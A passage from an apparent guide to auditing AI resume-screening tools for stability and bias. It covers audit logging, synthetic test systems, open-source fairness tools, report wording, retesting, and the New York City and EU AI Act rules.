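        answer, status = problem, "failed"
    log.save(job.id, status, answer, time_now(),
             system.version, system.settings, library.version)
```

With 200 resumes, this makes 600 queries. The program saves each result as it arrives, so a crash at query 590 loses only one answer. "No score" is separate from "failed" so that a product declining to score a resume, which an applicant might also experience, isn't confused with a problem such as a dropped internet connection at the auditor's office.

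Retries often cause trouble, so if a query times out and the program tries again, the log should keep both attempts. A program that records only the successful attempt will report that the product scored every resume, even if one in ten needed three attempts. Stored responses are a worse problem. Many programs reuse them to avoid paying for the same query twice, but an audit library that did this would return the first control's score for the second, and the noise floor would be exactly zero for any product.

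Owotogbe and colleagues say an audit should state which tool and version it used, the main settings and any known limitations. The log should also contain the random seed, so that others can reproduce the order of submission and the bootstrap samples. The seed cannot reproduce the vendor's scores, so the library should save the raw answers and run its whole analysis from the log. A critic can then try a different metric later, even if the product has changed or disappeared.

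### Privacy and small groups

A full log helps auditors find faults, but losing it would be dangerous because it may contain hundreds of resumes. The library can reduce this risk by keeping the files in an encrypted folder and recording only each file's code number and hash in the log. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. If two files have the same hash, the auditor can be practically certain they are identical without opening either. The key that connects code numbers with names should be stored separately from both the folder and the log, with a date for deleting it.

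If someone accidentally uploads a folder of resumes to a public code repository and deletes it the next day, the files usually remain in the repository's history. The library should ship with invented resumes for its examples and block uploads from the data folder by default.

The software should report every metric with a confidence interval, calculated using resampling by person, overall and for each subgroup named in the plan. If a subgroup is very small, such as two applicants over 60, reporting that one of them got a different decision provides almost no statistical evidence and may let a colleague guess who it was. The software could withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, but it should list those groups as inconclusive, because omitting them would suggest that the auditor had not examined them.

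### Testing the software on systems with known faults

An error in the audit software can lead an auditor to pass a bad product or fail a good one. The best protection is to test the software on synthetic systems, which are small programs whose instability the auditor chose and therefore knows.

| Synthetic system | What it does | What the library should report |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Gives the same text the same score in any format | Correlation of 1 and no flips |
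| Shifted | Adds 5 points to every PDF | Correlation of 1 and an average rise of 5 points |
| Two-way | Adds 30 points to half the PDFs and takes 30 from the rest | No general shift, but an average change of 30 points |
| Noisy | Adds errors with an SD of 5 to true scores with an SD of 15 | Correlation of about 0.90, and about 14% flips if half the applicants pass |
| Lottery | Passes 10% of applicants at random | About 18% flips |
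| Faulty | Returns nothing for one PDF in ten | 10% of results missing, with a list of which ones |

Testing the confidence intervals requires more than a single correct answer. The auditor should simulate the whole audit 1,000 times and count how many of the 95% intervals contain the true value. The count should be between about 936 and 964. If it is 880, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the program treated five versions of one person's resume as five separate people.

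The same simulation can test the audit plan. Under the earlier rule, a system passes if at most four of 200 decisions change. A synthetic system with a true flip rate of 3%, well above the 2% limit, would pass 28% of the time. The stricter version of the rule, which in practice allows no flips in a sample of 200, would pass that system less than 1% of the time. But it would also fail a system with a true rate of only 0.5% about 63% of the time. An employer and a vendor can argue about that trade-off before anyone pays for a query, and a library that shows them these numbers would probably prevent some bad audits.

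### Licences, documentation and upkeep

A permissive licence lets anyone, including vendors, use and alter an audit library freely. A vendor could then change the library, run it on its own product and advertise the result. Nobody can prevent this entirely, but if the audit report includes the library's version and a hash of the code, readers can check whether the code matches the public release.

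Documentation has to serve people who don't program as well as those who do. An employer's lawyer may need to know what a flip rate is, and the applicants' representative may want to know which changes the auditor tried. One short page for non-programmers and a full log for specialists would be more useful than a single dashboard for both.

Maintenance is the hardest requirement to meet because it never ends. Some of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted funders to pay for long-term maintenance, and one suggested giving tools an expiry date. The paper recommends that toolmakers plan for maintenance from the start, possibly with an organisation such as the Linux Foundation, which hosts several well-known audit tools. An expiry date is sensible and easy to add for code that connects to a vendor's website. If the connector goes six months without a successful test, it could stop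 running until someone has checked it.

It also makes sense to keep these connectors separate from the core library, because they break most often and carry most of the legal risk. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who used a data-collection tool called Ad Observer to study its advertising. If a vendor forced one connector offline, auditors could still use the statistics, the log and all the other connectors.

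### Four tools that measure stability differently

Several open-source tools promise to measure stability, but they do not measure the same thing.

Virny is the software most closely related to the personality audit's library, and Falaah Arif Khan and Julia Stoyanovich worked on both. *On Fairness and Stability* (2023) introduced it to measure estimator variance, or how much a model's predictions change when it is trained on different data. Herasymuk, Arif Khan and Stoyanovich describe a 2024 version that compares stability and uncertainty across groups and their intersections, such as women over 50. Users can also add their own datasets, models and measures of disparity, and Virny includes an interactive tool that produces "nutritional labels" for models.

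The other three tools come from different traditions. According to its documentation, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, vflow measures how much a result such as a model's accuracy depends on the analyst's choice of subsample or model. AFISP looks for the subgroups on which a model performs worst. Robustness Metrics, listed in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, checks whether predictions and their probabilities remain reliable under natural changes to the input.

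| Tool | What has to stay the same | What the auditor needs | Main gap for a hiring audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Rhea and colleagues | A person's scores after an irrelevant change | Scores from a customer account | Failed queries and text outputs |
| Virny | Predictions after retraining | Training data and a model to retrain | Products that the auditor can only query |
| vflow | A result, when the analyst's choices change | Data with known outcomes, and the modelling code | The same |
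| AFISP | Performance across subgroups | Predictions and the correct answers | Rejected applicants, whose later performance nobody knows |
| Robustness Metrics | Predictions after natural changes to the input | Logits, the raw numbers behind a prediction | Products that return only a decision |

Robustness Metrics comes closest to passing the file-format test, since it accepts any program that turns an input into logits. But the ready-made datasets listed in the catalogue contain images, so the auditor would have to supply the resumes and the treatments. Virny suits a cooperative audit in which the vendor allows retraining. An auditor with only a customer account would do better to start from the design of Rhea and colleagues and add the log, the repeats and the self-tests.

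Virny also illustrates the problem of upkeep. In June 2024 its developers added a glossary explaining how the library measures stability and what each metric means (Virny, 2024), and another release followed in September. But Snyk's package health page, *virny* (2024), listed only three contributors that autumn, and a library with so few can easily stall when one of them graduates. Those figures are two years old, so an auditor should check the current state of the project.

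### When default settings decide what gets audited

Most people leave most settings alone, so whoever chooses a tool's defaults partly designs every audit that uses it. Oracle's fairness library, for example, measures the gap between groups' selection rates as a difference unless the user asks for a ratio. Suppose an employer's software passes 90% of men and 75% of women for a warehouse job, and 5% of men and 3% of women for a management job. The default shows a larger gap for the warehouse job (15 percentage points versus 2), while the ratio shows a larger gap for the management job, where women pass at 60% of men's rate, compared with 83% for the warehouse job.

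| Job | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 15 percentage points | 0.83 |
| Management | 2 percentage points | 0.60 |

The warehouse job looks far worse by the default measure, while only the management job raises a warning under the four-fifths rule. Both measures are valid, but a user who keeps the default will investigate the wrong job if the four-fifths rule applies.

AFISP's defaults can affect an audit in ways that are easy to miss. By default, the smallest subset it examines contains 10% of the data, so applicants affected by a severe fault that touches 2% of the pool would make up at most a fifth of that subset, and the fault might not stand out. The documentation also advises adding a little random noise to break ties when many characteristics are discrete, but AFISP adds none by default. Hiring data has many discrete characteristics, such as whether someone has a degree.

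A stability library could go wrong in the same way. If it reported only a rank correlation by default, it would give a perfect result to the product in the earlier example that added ten points to every PDF and changed one decision in five. The vendor would then have no reason to look further. Optimizing for stability can also cause unfairness. *On Fairness and Stability* found this with an inaccurate classifier trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, where trying to make predictions more stable, and equally stable across groups, removed variation that could have corrected some of the bias.

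Audit software should provide defaults where there is a technically right answer and require a decision where there is a judgement about people. The library can randomise the order of submission, save failures and resample by person by default. It should not run until someone has entered the facets, the subgroups and the pass marks, with a sentence justifying each. Removing all defaults would not help. One interviewee told Ojewale and colleagues that many organisations have no idea where to start, and these organisations would go back to using spreadsheets if they had to choose forty settings themselves.

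Even then, the available tests will influence the choice. An auditor whose library makes file-format tests easy will run those. Owotogbe and colleagues advise starting with a clearly defined claim and only then looking for a test, which is harder when the software is already open. As a safeguard, the library can require the auditor to enter the claims from the interviews and system map before it displays its list of treatments. The report then lists any claim without a matching test as untested, including claims that no software could test.

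## Reporting the findings and deciding when to test again

The audit software's log records what happened to each file, but most people affected by an audit will see only the report. An employer may rely on it for a year, and a rejected applicant may cite it in a complaint. Neither can rerun the tests, so the report has to show them how far to trust the results.

### What a reader should be able to check

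*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on AI evaluations. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors who follow it also state their reasons, assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored how much 20 reports on leading AI models disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Only three reports disclosed anything in the last category, and they mostly described people hired to provide a human comparison, not the auditors. None described what changes would make its findings obsolete.

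Several of these reports came from companies evaluating their own models, so questions about choosing an auditor hardly applied to them. The scores also measure disclosure, so a report that fully describes a poor test can still score well. But similar gaps, such as the missing submission times in Privacy International's annex, weaken hiring audits.

The table shows what a report on the earlier file-format example could contain. The details are invented.

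| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, cut-off of 60, employer's settings attached |
| Dates | All 450 submissions on 9 November 2026 |
| Access | Customer account with scores; no access to the parser or model |
| Claim tested | The same text gets the same result as a PDF or as plain text |
| Claims not tested | Scans and elaborate layouts; whether scores predict performance |
| Pass mark | At most 2% of the 200 decisions change; fixed on 19 October, with a copy held by the works council |
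| Result | 16 decisions changed (8%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13% |
| Other tests | All listed, including those the system passed |
| Vendor's reply | Printed in full, with a list of corrections the auditor accepted |
| Payment | Fixed fee from the employer; no other business with the employer or vendor |
| Expiry | 9 November 2027, or earlier if the version, settings, cut-off or type of job changes |

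Readers need to see the tests a system passed as well as those it failed. If an auditor runs 20 independent significance tests at the 5% level on a perfectly stable system, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant shift. A report that included only the significant results would be misleading, as would a vendor's brochure that included only the passes.

The vendor should be able to correct factual errors but not change the auditor's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to point out such errors while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. Listing the accepted corrections separately from the vendor's objections lets readers see what changed.

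The report also needs a permanent web address. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the bias audits that New York City requires. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Another report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data, so they had to leave it out.

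### One finding in three wordings

Suppose that the employer in the example rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications. The vendor's engineer could receive this version of the finding:

> On 9 November 2026, version 4.2 gave 16 of 200 resumes (8%; 95% interval 5% to 13%) a different result at the cut-off of 60 when the auditors submitted the same text as a simple PDF instead of plain text. Fourteen passed only as text and two only as PDFs (exact sign test, *p* = 0.004). None of the 50 files submitted twice got a different result the second time. The system exceeds the 2% limit and fails the test. The auditors could not see the parser's output, so they do not know whether the parser or the scoring model is responsible.

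The employer needs to know what to do:

> Your software sometimes accepts an applicant who uploads a plain text resume but rejects the same applicant when the resume is a PDF, or the reverse. This happened with 8% of the resumes tested, four times the limit you agreed to. Because nobody reads applications that score below 60, some people have probably missed interviews because of their file type. We recommend that you stop automatic rejections until a new test shows the problem is fixed, and rescore the applications you have already rejected.

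The applicant needs to know what it means for her:

> The type of file you uploaded may have affected your result. In a test of 200 resumes, 14 passed only as plain text and two passed only as PDFs. This does not mean that your own result was wrong. The employer has agreed to score all rejected applications again by 15 January and will write to you if your result changes. You do not need to do anything.

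The auditor can include the promise to rescore only if the employer has made it in writing.

The engineer's version should add that fifty unchanged repeats are compatible with a noise floor of up to about 6%, although noise alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 14 to 2. The applicant's version omits the 8% because she might take it as the chance that she lost an interview over her file type. If 100 of the 200 PDFs scored below 60, then 14 of those 100 would have passed as text, so the chance for someone rejected with a PDF is nearer 14%. Asking a few applicants to explain the notice in their own words would show whether they understand it.

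### How far a conclusion can go

A failed stability test is evidence against a particular use of the system, so auditors should name that use in their conclusion. Passing the test is not evidence that the scores are valid or fair.

| Result | A supported conclusion | An unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | "The employer should not use this version to compare PDF and plain-text applicants at this cut-off." | "The software is useless." |
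| Pass | "For resumes like these, changing the format altered no more than 2% of decisions." | "The software is reliable and fair." |
| Inconclusive | "The test was too small to show whether the system meets the limit." | "The audit found no problem." |
| Not tested | "Nobody has checked scanned resumes." | A blank space |

Vendors tend to quote the most flattering sentence in an audit report, so the report should state the limits of a passing result in the same sentence as the result, or in the next one. The auditor's contract can also forbid the vendor to quote one without the other.

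### What to do about a failure

The employer can fix the fault, restrict how it uses the software, add human review or withdraw the software. Fixing is best when the cause is known and the vendor can correct it, as with a parser that scrambles columns. The auditor should then retest with new resumes, because the vendor may have adjusted the software until it handled the original 200 correctly.

Restricting how the software is used is often quicker than changing it. An employer could accept only plain text, or stop ranking people scored from resumes against people scored from LinkedIn profiles. This removes the inconsistency for applicants but leaves the software unchanged, so the report should still record that it failed for the wider use.

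Human review helps if reviewers can change the result. Suppose 13 of the 16 affected applicants scored within three points of 60 in both formats. If a recruiter read every application scoring from 57 to 63 without seeing the score, only three of the 200 applicants (1.5%) would still get a result that changed with the format and had no human review. But the auditor chose that range after seeing the scores, and recruiters can be inconsistent too, so the new process needs its own test.

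Withdrawing the software makes sense when it fails at its main purpose, the vendor will not fix it, and no narrower use is worthwhile. Whatever the employer decides, the report should name the person responsible and a deadline. People already rejected also need a remedy, since fixing the software only helps future applicants.

### When to test again

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions end. It recommends periodic in-depth audits, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The proposal is for companies that build the most advanced AI, but recruitment software also changes often.

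Results can shift even without a known update. In the Barcelona data, *Applied and Filtered* found that the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit of only one of those years would have described the other poorly.

| What changes | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model, parser or instructions to the model | Rescore a saved set of resumes; repeat the full audit if scores move by more than the noise floor |
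| Site or type of job | Test resumes from the new applicants |
| Cut-off | Recalculate the flip rate from the saved scores |
| Employer's settings or weights | Rescore the saved set with the new settings |
| Accepted inputs, such as video | Add a facet and test it |
| Alarm from drift monitoring, or a credible complaint | Investigate the cause, then repeat the affected tests |
| Nothing, for a year | Repeat the main tests anyway |

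Changing a cut-off affects only the decisions, not the software's scores, so an auditor who saved the scores can check the new cut-off without repeating the test. The auditor has to run the test again if they saved only the decisions.

A full audit after every update would be impractical for a product with monthly releases, like Talenteria. Rescoring a saved set of resumes takes little work, but it can miss changes in how the software responds to different formats, so the set should include a few altered versions of each resume. The employer's contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance. Otherwise, the employer may not learn of an update until the scores jump.

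### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools that have not had a bias audit within the past year. The audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact (New York City, 2021). According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city department that enforces the law, the audit must at least include impact ratios and the rates used to calculate them, including for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law therefore does not require a stability test, though an auditor may add one.

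Instability can also leave the required numbers unchanged. For tools that give scores, *The Rules of the City of New York* defines the scoring rate as the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. If an update adds ten points to everyone's score, the median also rises by ten points and every impact ratio stays the same, even though more people pass a fixed cut-off.

The median can also hide disparities. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 are men and five are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

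Employers must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the date they started using the tool. DCWP's list does not include the software version or who paid the auditor. Its guide says an employer can rely on an audit for a year and does not mention updates as a reason to repeat it sooner. It also says the law requires no specific action if an audit suggests disparate impact, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

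Few audits are easy to find. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the study behind *Null Compliance*, in which students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website. Of the 267 employers with open jobs covered by the law, the students found audit reports for 14 (5%) and notices to applicants for 12 (4%). The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it.

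Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8, but that 20% of the ratios had missing information. *Applied and Filtered* gives the 96% as a share of *audits*, which is a much stronger claim because one audit contains many ratios.

Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also selects 20 of 100 applicants whose sex is unknown. If those 100 were all women, the ratio would be 0.65. If they were all men, it would be 0.78, with men now selected less often than women. An even split would give about 0.92. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold once they allowed for missing data. The audits of those tools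 therefore cannot rule out a ratio below the threshold, but this does not show that the tools discriminate. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

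The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Inspectors could use a demonstration to submit the same resume twice, although the law doesn't require it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Both law firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in stressing the risk. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

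### What the EU will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring stability. Providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, must design them to be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and their performance on all three counts must stay consistent over the system's whole life. Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and resist manipulation.

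The article sets no maximum flip rate and does not mention repeat tests. A provider could argue that its software performs consistently if it correctly assesses 80% of applicants every month, even if it misjudges different people each time. The requirement on errors and inconsistencies is more useful to an auditor. It arguably covers a parser that misreads PDFs, and a provider would struggle to show compliance without testing for such faults.

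More detail should come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing. The draft on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Applied and Filtered*, citing the European Commission, reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 moved the date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. An employer buying software now could ask for stability test results in the contract instead of waiting.

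Most hiring products will not need an outside auditor under the Act, because Article 43 lets providers of recruitment software assess their own systems before deployment. Verma and colleagues nevertheless include employment among the fields in which independent "notified bodies" carry out the assessment. Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. That is a better trigger than New York's fixed schedule, although the provider will often be the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

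### Independence and false assurance

Under New York City's rules, an auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, at any point during the audit. But the rules do not stop an auditor from taking a job with the vendor soon after the audit ends. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may arrange an independent audit of its own tool.

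Auditors who depend on vendors for work may avoid displeasing them. A vendor could also approach several firms and hire the most lenient. An auditor could try different datasets until the ratios look good, which earlier work cited by Gerchick and colleagues calls "discrimination-hacking". *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and new ways of paying auditors. It also proposes a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI audits, so they may gain from greater demand for audits, but these safeguards would also restrict their own work.

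Auditors who take no money from the vendor can have other interests. A campaign group or a journalist, for example, may get more attention for a failure than for a pass. Setting the pass marks in advance and publishing every result protects both the vendor from auditors who benefit from a failure and applicants from auditors who are too lenient.

Critics also argue that audits give false assurance, or "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues quote early news coverage claiming that New York's law made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law sets no threshold for the results. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) describes employers who ask a vendor whether its tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed, and move on. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, told Dunham that "the legal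 exposure sits with the hiring firm", so an employer that relies on such a report may be taking a risk without knowing it.

A narrow published audit is better than none for researchers with hundreds of hours to examine it. Gerchick and colleagues could identify missing data and unsuitable metrics only because the law had forced employers to publish. But such an audit does little for an applicant or a small employer who sees only the word "passed". None of these studies measures how often employers have kept a bad tool because of an audit, so the size of the harm is unknown. An auditor can reduce it by omitting any overall seal or grade and giving a separate verdict for each claim, with the untested claims listed on the first page.
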